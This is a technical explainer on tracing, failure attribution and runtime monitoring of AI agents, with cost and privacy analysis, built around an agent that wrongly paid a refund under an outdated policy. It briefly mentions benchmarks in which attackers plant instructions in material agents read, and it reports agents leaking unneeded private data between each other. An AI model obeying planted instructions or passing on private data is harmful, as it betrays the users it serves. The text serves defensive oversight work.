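The violations clearly helped in two groups and made little difference in the other two. The largest gain was on τ-bench, where the shop's written policy gave AgentRx definite rules to test. The paper's main reported result, a 75% average improvement, is relative to an adapted Who&When method, which was weaker than the judge alone on τ-bench. The high scores on Flash are largely due to its short runs, since a guess among three steps is right a third of the time.

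A list of violations can also mislead the judge. In one Flash run, a query failed because a server was unreachable, but most of the violations wrongly pointed to how the agent had written its queries. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not. The judge focused on a consequence of that mistake, a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

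Judges can often name the kind of failure more easily than the step that caused it. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a system that repairs agent harnesses, tested diagnoses by replay and found a large difference between naming the kind and naming the step. But engineers can't tell from the kind of failure where to work. In the runs Wang and colleagues studied, failures labeled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin. One checker approved a made-up fact, another repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, and a third checked a solution to the wrong task because an earlier handoff had garbled the task.

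### Trained predictors

A team with enough labelled failures can also train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* creates these labelled failures automatically. It replays failed runs with corrections to find which steps caused the failure, and it plants faults at known positions in runs. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, also uses planted faults. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a failure. Planted faults have exact labels, but they may look different from natural mistakes.

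Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, compared three trained predictors on runs like those in the training data and on Who&When:

| Predictor | Right step, familiar kind of run | Right step, Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| StepFinder | 52.7% | 19.0% |
| ASCon | 63.3% | 20.1% |

StepFinder treats a run as a sequence and learns how the run's meaning changes over time. ASCon also learns from how each agent behaved across all its steps. Both lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar systems, where random guessing would score about 14%. A team that changes its agent's design can expect a similar drop and would need to retrain the predictor.

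Even so, a weak predictor can provide useful hints. When Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro ASCon's scores along with the Who&When log, the model's step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, which was also well above ASCon's accuracy alone.

A small model's internal activity may also contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, and it found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the classifier was trained on other Who&When runs, so it too could be less accurate on unfamiliar systems.

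### Comparing repeated runs

If the same task sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, an engineer can run it several times and look for events that go with failure. Programmers have long used this approach, called spectrum analysis, on ordinary software, and a method called FAMAS applies it to agents by repeatedly replaying a failed task. A common formula for ordinary software, the Ochiai score, gives each event a suspiciousness between 0 and 1:

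suspiciousness = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the event, and p is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the shop runs the refund request ten times on a test copy of its system. Four runs wrongly pay the customer and six don't:

| Event | Failed runs (of 4) | Successful runs (of 6) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
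| Planner makes a plan | 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Search query leaves out the word "current" | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Search passes on version 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Agent pays the customer | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

For the third event, the score is 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.89. In the one successful run with version 3, the agent asked an employee, who refused the refund.

The payment has the highest score because it is the failure itself. The formula measures which events accompany failure, not their order, so the engineer should look for the earliest event with a high score, which here is the search. The method also needs some variation between runs, because if the search returned version 3 every time and all ten runs failed, every event in the table that occurred in all of them would score 1.

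### Testing a suspected step by replay

A person or model reading a log can only hypothesize about which step caused a failure. An engineer can test the hypothesis by replay, which means running the agent again from a saved point, with or without a change. For the refund run, the engineer would restore the state just before the search returned its result, substitute version 4 of the policy, and let the agent continue. If the agent now refuses the refund, the result supports the hypothesis. If the agent still pays the refund, something else is also wrong.

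AGDebugger, a tool from 2025, lets a person manually look for the step that caused a failure. It shows the messages between agents, and the user can go back to one, edit it and continue from there.

There are two ways to rebuild the steps before the change. The first is to feed the agent its recorded results. SymTrace, a system described in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), does this by restarting the agents, intercepting each call to a model or tool, and comparing it with the logged call. If they match, the agent gets the recorded result; otherwise, the replay stops. From the chosen step onward, the calls are live again.

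The second way is to repeat the recorded actions. *VERSE* starts each replay in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and repeats the coding agent's commands and file edits in order. This gives the agent real files to continue working on, but this method is unsuitable for actions such as payments.

Both need more than an ordinary log:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
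|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A newer model avoids the mistake, and the engineer credits the repair |
| Every model reply and raw tool result, in order | The steps before the change come out differently |
| State of the environment, including databases, files, search index and memory | The search finds a policy that someone has since corrected |
| Versions of the code, prompts and tools | The harness builds a different prompt |
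| Date and time of the run | Rules that depend on dates give different answers |

In the refund case, the result of a rerun depends on the date. The order was 45 days old when the agent paid the refund, and about 76 days old when the accountant questioned the payment. If an engineer reran the request that day, the agent would refuse the refund even under the old 60-day policy, and the engineer might conclude that the failure was a fluke.

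Message logs alone are not enough to replay a failure. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When logs, so they ran the tasks again and saved the full state at each step. A team that wants to replay live failures has to start saving this state before the failures happen.

### Results from DoVer and SymTrace

DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, automates the cycle of suspecting a step and replaying the run. It divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, and a model proposes a faulty step in each. A model then edits the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, and DoVer replays the run from that point three times. The edited replays succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier research questions, and 49.0% on maths problems.

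DoVer counts a hypothesis as supported if at least two of the three replays succeed, partly supported if the agents carried out the edit and got measurably further, and refuted if they carried it out without getting further.

| Tasks | Hypotheses | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web assistance | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, research questions | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
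| Easier research questions | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

More than half of the 234 tests were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't do what the edited instruction asked. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. Even these results were useful. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

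Refuting a hypothesis saves an engineer from fixing the wrong thing. In a question about train passengers, the model's hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and the replays still failed when DoVer instructed it to open the file.

A successful replay shows that the edit can make the run succeed, but does not prove that the edited step caused the failure. More than one edit may be enough on its own. In the refund run, for example, correcting either step 2 or step 4 would work. The edited instruction may also contain helpful advice that the original agent couldn't have known. *CARE* (2026), a system that improves customer-service agents, therefore limits its corrective guidance to what the agent could have acted on at that point. It also varies the model, the written procedure and the tools separately where it can,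 and allows "unknown" as an answer.

Luan and colleagues measured how much replay improves on starting the task again. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems doing web tasks:

| | Whole task again | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in a single try | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Same failure in all three tries | 41.4% | 52.4% |

Almost a third of the complete reruns did not reproduce the failure, even though the model's temperature was zero, the least random setting. Replay helped, but it still did not reproduce the failure about a fifth of the time, because the steps after the chosen point run live.

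They then tried to repair the runs. Restarting the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of them within three attempts. A single edit at a suspicious step, based on evidence in the trace, repaired 20.2%. Feedback at the right step was more useful than restarting, though four in five runs still failed. The gain is larger than the three percentage points that replay added to attribution accuracy on TraceElephant, but that accuracy measures agreement with human labels, not repaired runs.

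### Payments and luck

A careless replay of the refund run could pay the customer another $120. Before the change, the agent receives recorded replies and no request reaches the payment service, but after the change every call is live. The team should therefore connect replays to a test version of the payment service, or to a stand-in that returns realistic replies, and do the same for emails, orders and anything else that affects people outside the team. Each replay should also have its own copy of the agent's memory, so that notes from an experiment don't reach real customers.

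A stand-in can hide a fault in the real service. If the replay works with the stand-in but the live agent keeps failing, the service may be the cause.

Luck is the other problem. A replay can succeed because the model happened to choose differently, with no help from the edit. Suppose an unchanged replay would succeed 30% of the time. The probability that at least two of three replays succeed is then:

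3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

A useless edit would pass DoVer's test for a supported hypothesis about 22% of the time. The remedy is to also replay the run without the edit, from the same point and the same number of times. Three replays of each are too few, because if two edited replays succeed and no unchanged ones do, chance alone would produce a result like that one time in five. With ten of each, if nine edited replays succeed and only one unchanged replay does, that probability falls below one in 1,000.

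Small samples are also a problem in research. In one run in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the estimated chance of success rose from one in eight at the start to six in eight at step 5, and the paper treats even this increase as within the noise. To avoid accepting a repair that worked by luck, *VERSE* requires a second replay to succeed as well.

### From a failed run to a permanent check

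A team could handle each serious failure as follows:

1. Save the trace and the state of the environment before routine deletion removes them. For the refund, this includes the search index of 1 December and the date of the run.
2. Confirm that the failure is real and that it came from the agent. The harness may have supplied the final answer, or the test that reported the failure may be faulty.
3. Start from the wrong result and follow the inputs back. Record the earliest mistake, any checker that missed it, and the point where the harm became permanent.
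4. Ask a model for its two or three most likely steps, using a log with numbered steps and complete inputs. With the current accuracy on long logs, its first choice alone will often be wrong.
5. Replay the run unchanged, with stand-ins for payments and messages, to find out how often it fails.
6. Change one thing at the suspected step and replay it equally often. If the result doesn't improve, test the next suspect. If no suspect explains the failure, record the cause as unknown.
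7. Have a person approve the conclusion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the automated proposal separately from the attribution that the reviewer signs, so that later readers can tell them apart.
8. Repair the component, and search the other traces for the same fault, such as other approvals based on version 3.
9. Add a permanent check at the earliest place where a program can recognise the fault.

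For the refund, the permanent check is the version rule on the search result. The team should also keep the failed run as a test case and run it after every change to the agent, with the clock set to the original date. The old index should trigger the rule. With a copy of the index that lacks version 3, the agent should read the 30-day policy and refuse the refund. The team also needs a third case, in which a 20-day-old order under the current policy ends in a payment, because an agent that refused every refund would otherwise pass.

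## What logging and checking cost

When a team records every step, checks the outputs and replays failures, customers wait longer, logs take up storage, model providers charge for each judge call, and engineers spend time on rules, alerts and investigations. It helps to estimate these four burdens separately, because they differ greatly in size and reducing one can increase another.

### Delay

Recording an agent's run barely slows it down. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, traced eight agents that did research, coding, customer service and other work. The agents used the open model gpt-oss-120b on a server with two graphics processors. Tracing added 0.1% to the time a request took, and the program that collected the traces used less than 5% of one processor core.

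Yuan and colleagues estimated ClawTrace's overhead at about 0.3% of running time. Sending the log took a median of 445 milliseconds, and the median run lasted 147 seconds. Ten tasks run both with and without tracing gave results of the same quality, although ten is too few to rule out a small effect. Probes in the operating system add more overhead, an average of 2.9% for AgentSight.

Checks that call a model are much slower. TraceGrant has a model turn the user's request into a contract before the run, and then checks every action against it. Liao and colleagues measured the delay with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads:

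| | AgentDojo, no checks | AgentDojo, TraceGrant | ASB, no checks | ASB, TraceGrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 22.9 s | 30.2 s | 25.0 s | 35.1 s |
| Time that 5% of tasks exceeded | 49.4 s | 68.4 s | 32.7 s | 45.0 s |
| Model calls per task | 5.75 | 6.75 | 3.03 | 4.20 |
| Tokens per task | 40,692 | 55,845 | 2,633 | 3,279 |

Average time rose by a factor of 1.32 on AgentDojo and 1.41 on ASB, while token use rose by a factor of 1.37 on AgentDojo and 1.25 on ASB. On both benchmarks, each task took roughly one extra model call, which is a larger share of the work when the task is short. On AgentDojo, tokens grew faster than calls because the prompts also had to include the contract's state.

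An extra seven seconds hardly matters to a customer waiting for an email about a refund, but it matters in a live chat. The shop can shorten the delay by making customers wait only for checks that guard irreversible actions, such as payments. Other checks can run after the agent has replied.

### Why full logs grow with the square of the run

The average trace in the XPerf tests took up 4.6 MB, and the largest, from a research agent, more than 27 MB. Most of the data was the content of the model calls. The system wrote ordinary trace data to disk at 80 kB per second, and the inputs and outputs added another 250 kB per second.

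Logs grow this large because the harness usually resends the whole history with every model call. If each call adds *a* tokens, the first prompt contains *a* tokens, the second 2*a*, and the Nth N*a*. A log that stores every prompt in full therefore contains:

a × (1 + 2 + … + N) = a × N(N + 1) / 2 tokens

If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the calls use 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 2.55 million input tokens in total. At 4 bytes per token, logging every input in full takes about 10 MB, while logging only the new text (50 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens) takes 0.4 MB. Doubling the run to 100 calls doubles the new text to 0.8 MB but roughly quadruples the full log to 40 MB.

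Many runs are shorter than this. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, counted 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls in 4,641 test requests, an average of about 14 and 25 per request. But some runs are much longer than average. The coding agent in the XPerf tests made 17 model calls on average, and one request in 20 needed more than 39. Wang and colleagues found that the slowest requests were mainly those in which an agent had stopped making progress but kept calling the model and its tools. So the runs with the largest logs are often the ones an engineer will want to read.

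The log grows more slowly if the harness shortens the history. Once prompts reach a fixed limit, each further call adds about the same amount to it.

### Storing each piece once

A team can avoid the repetition by storing the first prompt in full and, for each later call, only a reference to the previous call and the messages added since then. To rebuild the prompt for call 30, a program starts with the first prompt and adds the 29 later sets of messages in order.

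The other common method uses content hashes, the short fingerprints that the refund agent's retrieval record already contains. It works like this:

1. The logging code splits each prompt into pieces, such as the instructions, the tool definitions, each message and each retrieved document.
2. It computes a hash of each piece and stores the piece under that hash, unless a copy is already there.
3. In the span for the model call, it stores the list of hashes in order.

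In the 50-call example, with one new piece per call, the lists contain 1,275 hashes in total. At 32 bytes each, they add about 41 kB to the 0.4 MB of text. The lists still grow with the square of the run length, but each 32-byte hash replaces 8 kB of text.

Different runs can also share stored pieces, such as the agent's instructions and the current policy. Search results may repeat too. In one live search application studied by Chang and colleagues, 27% of the distinct queries occurred more than once, and these made up 67% of all searches. Runs can share a stored result only if the text is identical, so even a changed timestamp means storing a new piece.

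A program can rebuild a prompt exactly from its stored pieces only if the log also records their order, the role of each message, the model settings, and the version of the code that joined them. If the harness deletes or summarises old messages, the log must record that too, or the rebuilt prompt will contain text the model did not receive. A hash of each complete prompt lets a program confirm that the rebuilt version matches the original.

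One lost piece can make many later prompts impossible to rebuild. If the team stores only the differences between prompts, it can limit the damage by saving a full copy every 20 calls and after each summary. If prompts share stored pieces, the team must keep each piece until no trace refers to it.

A complete copy of the request may not contain everything the model received. When a request includes tools, Anthropic's service automatically adds a special system prompt, according to the company's *Pricing*. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this adds 286 tokens that won't appear in the customer's own log.

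### Choosing which runs to keep

Sampling reduces the overhead further by keeping only some of the traces. The simplest method selects runs as they start, for example a random 1%, and adds almost no overhead to the rest. The first component makes the selection and passes it on in the flags of the `traceparent` header, so the other components record spans only for the selected runs.

Google could rely on a small sample for Dapper because a slow server affects thousands of requests, but a small sample can miss rare failures. If 100 of 100,000 runs fail in a certain way, a 1% sample contains one of them on average and has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of containing none. If only five runs fail that way, the chance of containing none rises to 95%.

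The loss is worse when the evidence is spread across several runs, as with the wrong memory note saved in March and used in June. If the team keeps a random 1% of traces, choosing each independently, it will have both traces in only 1 of 10,000 such cases on average.

The team can instead decide which runs to keep after they end, when it knows the outcomes. It could keep every run that had an error, a failed check, a human override or an unusual number of steps, along with a random 5% of the rest. This saves storage but not the work of recording, because every component still has to produce all its spans for every run. A collector must also hold the spans until the run ends, which can take a long time. Chang and colleagues found that live sessions often sit idle for minutes to hours between steps.

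Sampling at the end can still lose silent failures. The original refund run returned six successes and nobody questioned it for a month, so a rule that kept only runs with errors would have discarded it. The shop would have kept it only through the version rule or by chance in the random 5%.

Engineers also have to correct any rates they compute from such a sample. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 runs fail, and the team keeps all of them plus 5% of the 99,000 successes. The stored traces then contain 1,000 failures and 4,950 successes, a failure rate of about 17%. Counting each stored success 20 times gives the true rate of 1%.

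### Recording more after a warning

Another approach is to record little in normal operation and more once a problem appears. *Wherefore Art Thou?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Lumos, a tool that does this for ordinary distributed software. Before any fault occurs, Lumos analyses the program's source code to find which values can affect which others. When a bug appears, a developer identifies the line where it became visible. Lumos then records the values that could have led to it, up to a set limit on overhead, and waits for the bug to happen again.

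Chen and colleagues tested Lumos on two difficult bugs in the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files across many machines. During debugging, the file system handled about 10% less work under heavy load, and developers had enough evidence to find the cause within five occurrences of each bug.

Lumos can't simply do the same for an agent, because the source code doesn't show how a model will use the text in its prompt. A team can still build a simple version. When the refund agent's stale-result alert goes off, the software could start recording the search module's queries and results in full. With about 80 stale searches a day, the engineer would have an example within an hour during normal trading.

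This works badly for rare faults, because the details of the first occurrence are already lost, and collecting five examples of a monthly fault takes five months. A short-term buffer helps by keeping the full content of each run for a day or so. If a check fails or a customer complains during that time, the software moves the content to permanent storage.

### How long to keep each record

Old traces are less likely to be useful, so a team can delete the bulky parts first. A plan for the refund agent might look like this:

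| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces of ordinary runs | 90 days | Most complaints and accounting queries arrive by then |
| Full traces of failed or disputed runs, and a random 1% of the rest | 1 year | Test cases, and a baseline for comparison |
| Short summary of every run | 3 years | Long-term trends, and a list of affected runs if a fault emerges late |

The accountant questioned the $120 refund about 31 days after the payment. With a 30-day limit, the shop would have deleted the trace about a day before that. Legal retention periods may override a plan like this.

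ClawTrace produces summaries of a suitable size, 1.2 to 1.8 kB each, that list the run's total cost, its five most expensive spans, repeated tool calls and failed steps. At 1.5 kB each, 100,000 summaries need only 150 MB. For the refund agent, the shop should add the version of each document the agent used, so that the summaries show which runs relied on the 60-day policy.

### Fees for analysing many traces

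Model fees are easy to justify when the model saves people a lot of reading. People needed 22 minutes per run for the AgentRx benchmark, and at that rate 250 traces would take 92 hours. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in a whole collection of traces. Agents called scouts read a sample and propose explanations for failures, then agents called investigators test each explanation against every trace and count how often it holds.

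Manglik and colleagues compared it with other ways of producing a report, including a single coding agent and a coding agent with sub-agents. The costs and times are averages over two benchmarks, one of spreadsheet tasks and one of expert-level academic questions:

| | Single coding agent | Coding agent with sub-agents | Insights Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per analysis | $5.13 | $38.09 | $44.21 |
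| Average time | 15 min | 34 min | 48 min |
| Comparisons won against other reports | 14.6% | 60.7% | 76.0% |
| Quality score, from 0 to 3 | 0.67 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Spreadsheet tasks solved after engineers used the report | Not tested | 43.2% | 57.4% |

A judge model decided the comparisons and quality scores in the other rows, so the last row is the most useful. Six engineers per group had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent using a report. The group with the Insights Generator report did better by 14 percentage points. On spreadsheet tasks, Insights Generator was also the cheaper of the two, at about $17 per analysis compared with at least $33. Its average cost is higher because the academic questions had longer traces, which cost about $71 to analyse. Everyone in a group had the same report, so the test compares only two particular reports. It also doesn't show how engineers would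 have done with a report from the single coding agent.

The benefit is much less clear on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks, where each analysis cost about $174 without a spending limit. A coding agent repeatedly revised the tested agent after reading new reports, and its best version solved 42 of 144 tasks, compared with about 31 for the original. But a team wouldn't know in advance which version was best, and the one chosen using a separate set of validation tasks solved only 28. When the coding agent had the raw traces and no report, its chosen version solved 39. Each result comes from a single trial, so Manglik and colleagues have not shown that the reports were worth the price for this kind of work.

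The choice of model also affects the price. The average of $44 assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 was used for most of the analysis, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. With the open model GLM-5.3 Flash, the APEX-Agents report cost $19 instead of $174, and the judge preferred the cheaper report. A team should test a cheaper model before giving up on analysing whole collections of traces.

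### Cost per step and cached tokens

Engineers often want to know which steps cost the most, and a trace can give a badly wrong answer. Providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed and stored in a cache. In November 2026, Anthropic charged these prices per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Kind of token | Price |
|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 |
| Input written to the five-minute cache | $2.50 |
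| Input read from the cache | $0.10 |
| Output | $10.00 |

Consider two steps. In an early step, the agent reads a new document of 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In a late step, it sends a history of 98,000 cached tokens with 2,000 new ones and writes 200. If all new input goes into the cache, the costs are:

| | Cost if the trace ignores the cache | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | $0.050 | $0.060 |
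| Late step | $0.202 | $0.017 |

An engineer who ignored the cache would try to shorten the late step, although the early one costs more than three times as much.

Yuan and colleagues built ClawTrace to record the four kinds of token separately. In their 50 spreadsheet runs, cached tokens made up 30% to 50% of the input, and they say that charging these at the full rate would overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0. But they give the cache price as 10% of the normal price in one place and 25% in another, and at those prices the input cost would be overstated by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.8. The error in the total cost would be smaller still, because output costs the same either way.

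For long runs at current prices, the error can be much larger. In the 50-call example, 2.45 million of the 2.55 million input tokens repeat earlier text. The input would cost $5.10 at the full rate, but about $0.50 if every repeated token came from the cache.

Careless logging can also raise the bill by preventing prompt caching, which works only if the start of the prompt stays the same. One research agent in the XPerf tests put a timestamp at the start of its instructions, and less than 1% of its input came from the cache. Removing the timestamp raised the share to around 30%. Putting a new trace identifier at the top of every prompt would cause the same problem, so identifiers belong in the request's metadata.

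### A monthly budget for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 requests a month, and the shop is choosing between three designs. The first records only metadata, meaning names, timings and status codes. The second records the full content of every run and has a judge model check each step in a random 5% of runs. The third has the judge check every step of every run. The budget uses these figures:

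| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge | 15 model calls per run | Average of 14.9 for customer service in the XPerf tests |
| Content | 1,000 new tokens per call, or 60 kB per run | Assumption, with each piece stored once |
| Metadata | 30 kB per run | Assumption |
| Time in storage | 90 days | Assumption |
| Storage price | $3 per GB per month | OpenAI's price for file-search storage, November 2026 |
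| Judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens | Anthropic's list price, November 2026 |
| Judge call | 4,000 tokens in and 200 out, without caching | Assumption |
| Flags | 377 per 10,000 steps | Same assumptions as in the earlier judge example (1% of steps wrong, 80% of those caught, 3% false alarms) |
| Review | 2 minutes per flag, at $100 an hour | Assumption, December 2026 |

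The storage price of $0.10 per GB per day comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which lists it for files that a model can search, not for logs. Plain storage usually costs much less, so the budget probably overstates the cost of storage.

Each judge call costs 4,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 200 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.01. The monthly costs are then:

| | Metadata only | Full content, 5% of runs judged | Full content, all runs judged |
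|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | $27 | $81 | $81 |
| Judge fees | $0 | $750 | $15,000 |
| Review of flags | $0 | $9,425 | $188,500 |
| **Total** | **$27** | **$10,256** | **$203,581** |

These totals leave out the time needed to build the system and investigate confirmed failures. They also leave out storage for the judge's verdicts, which would add at most about $11.

Storing full content costs $54 a month more than storing only metadata, which is about the price of half an hour of an engineer's time. One investigation like that of the $120 refund could easily save more than that. If the shop stored every prompt in full instead of storing each piece once, storage would still cost only $459 a month. At the same rate, storing traces that averaged 4.6 MB would cost $4,140 a month, so storing each piece once matters more for agents with long runs.

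Judging every step would cost nearly twice as much as running the agent. With Sonnet 5.5, good caching and 200 output tokens per call, the agent's model fees would be about $7,800 a month. The judge would cost more because it reads new material at full price, while the agent reads most of its history from the cache.

The shop can reduce the judge's fees in several ways. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet, which would cut the fees from $15,000 to $750. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna has the same list prices for input and output as Haiku. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits checks on finished runs but not checks on a payment the agent is about to make. A cascade that sent only 3.1% of steps to the judge, the share in Agent-Sentry's main test, would cut Sonnet's fees to $465.

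But a cheaper judge saves money only if it doesn't raise many more false alarms. Each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate would create about 14,850 more flags a month, which would cost $49,500 to review. Sonnet costs $14,250 more than Haiku in the third design, so it would be cheaper overall if its false-alarm rate were 0.3 percentage points lower.

Reviewing 56,550 flags a month would take 1,885 hours, so the shop would have to review only some of them, such as those on large payments or those that a second judge call confirms. Judging every step makes sense mainly when software can act on the verdict without a person, for example by having the agent fetch the policy again.

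The 5% sample is enough to measure common problems. If a fault affects 100 runs a month, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it affects ten, there is a 60% chance that the sample misses them all. Sampling after the run also can't stop a wrong payment. For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to store full content, run the fixed rules on every request, judge a random 5% of finished runs, and add one live judge call before each payment. If the agent approves 70% of requests, the 70,000 extra calls would cost $700 a month, and staff would need time to review the payments they block.

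## Private data, tampering and legal duties

Storing the full content of every refund run costs the shop little, but that content includes customers' names, emails and payment details. Engineers need much of it. In the TraceElephant tests, hiding each step's inputs cut the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 19%. But anyone who breaks into the log store can read the same inputs, and so can any employee with more access than their job requires.

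Logs can also expose data about people who have never used the agent. Anthropic warns that traces from Claude for Outlook can contain other people's emails, attachments and calendar entries, and sometimes the titles of their meetings. The software records a tool's input when the tool starts, so the log can include an email that Claude drafted but the user never sent.

### Private data in messages between agents

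El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much private data moves inside a system of agents. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task typically came with 29 private fields, of which the agents needed about three. To book an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. They counted any appearance of an unneeded field, word for word or paraphrased, as a leak.

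Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator and a worker:

| Where the unneeded data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final answer leaked nothing, but the messages or memory contained unneeded data. These were about three-fifths of the two-agent runs with a leak, so a team that checked only final answers would miss most of them.

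A smaller test examined tool inputs and system logs in 100 tasks per model. Unneeded data reached the tool inputs in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. It appeared more often in the logs, which included the models' reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74% for tool inputs and 85% for logs.

These leaks mostly stayed inside the system, so they measure exposure rather than harm. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may leak less. The rate also depends heavily on the tasks. In a separate test of four agent frameworks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked data in messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated attacks in the main test, but their figures don't support this, because the main test's rate without attacks was 69.3%.

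A complete trace gathers the data from all these channels in one place, which can make it more sensitive than any one of them.

### What the default settings leave out

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and replies by default because of storage costs, legal requirements, and the need for different access rules for operational data and user data. Teams that need the content can put it on the spans, an approach OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span.

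The Claude Agent SDK also leaves content out of its spans by default. They hold durations, model names, tool names and usually token counts. Anthropic advises developers to leave content capture off unless their company has approved the log system for the data the agent handles.

With these defaults, the refund trace would not show why the mistake happened, and turning on content capture after the accountant's query would be too late for that run. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey of agent logs that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded.

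However, a policy's version number explained the wrong refund, and it doesn't identify any customer. A team can therefore decide field by field what to log, instead of turning logging on or off for all content. It can record document versions, rule names and error codes on every span, while customers' own words need more protection.

### Redaction before export

Redaction means removing private values from the log. It should happen before the data leaves the agent's machine:

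1. The logging code makes a copy of the prompt, reply or tool result.
2. It searches the copy for private values, such as card numbers and email addresses.
3. It replaces each one with a label, such as `[EMAIL]`.
4. It sends the redacted copy to the log store.

OpenTelemetry's conventions provide for a hook, which is developer-written code that can change messages before the instrumentation writes them to a span.

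The agent itself should keep working with the original text. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested redacting live messages and memory in 120 tasks. Leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the agents sometimes needed the redacted data. Redacting only the log avoids this drop, but it doesn't stop agents from sharing too much with each other.

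Simple redaction by pattern matching found only 18% of the leaks in 1,000 labelled excerpts, because most of the leaks were paraphrases. A search for diagnosis codes, for example, won't find "is being treated for diabetes". A small language model found 93%, but also flagged 6% of the clean excerpts. A team that uses a model for redaction should run it on its own machines, to avoid sending the private text to yet another company.

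Redaction can also remove the value that caused the fault. Suppose the refund agent copies a bank account number incorrectly and pays a stranger. The log would show this:

```
customer's email     "Please refund account [ACCOUNT]"
payment tool input   {"account": "[ACCOUNT]", "amount_usd": 120}
```

The two numbers were different, but their labels are identical. Passwords and access keys are an exception. Engineers almost never need their actual values, so the log should record only that a password or key was present.

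### Pseudonyms

Pseudonyms solve part of this problem by giving each value its own label. Engineers often call these labels tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that models process. If the customer's account becomes `acct_7e21` and the stranger's becomes `acct_b904`, the engineer can see that the agent paid the wrong account. The same value always gets the same pseudonym, so the engineer can also follow one customer through several runs. A separate table that only a few people can access links the pseudonyms to the real values.

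The software shouldn't create pseudonyms with an ordinary hash. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so an attacker could hash all of them and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Pseudonyms show whether two values are the same, but not how they differ. If a search fails because one system stores "José" and another "Jose", the log will show two unrelated labels instead of the missing accent. The remaining text can also identify someone. For example, few people in a small town will have returned a wedding dress on a particular day.

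### Encrypted content with a reference in the span

A team that needs the exact text can encrypt it and keep it apart from the spans. The span for the policy search would then look like this:

```
{
  "span": 5,
  "operation": "look up the document",
  "document_id": "refund-policy",
  "document_version": 3,
  "customer": "cust_4d02",
  "content_ref": "private-store/2026-12-03/5c90",
  "status": "success"
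}
```

An engineer could find the outdated policy from this span without opening the private store. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions had not defined a common way to write such references, so one company's software may not be able to follow references written by another's.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a way to open only selected records. A master key generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a key for each event. The company can give an auditor the keys to three events without letting the auditor open any others. But anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

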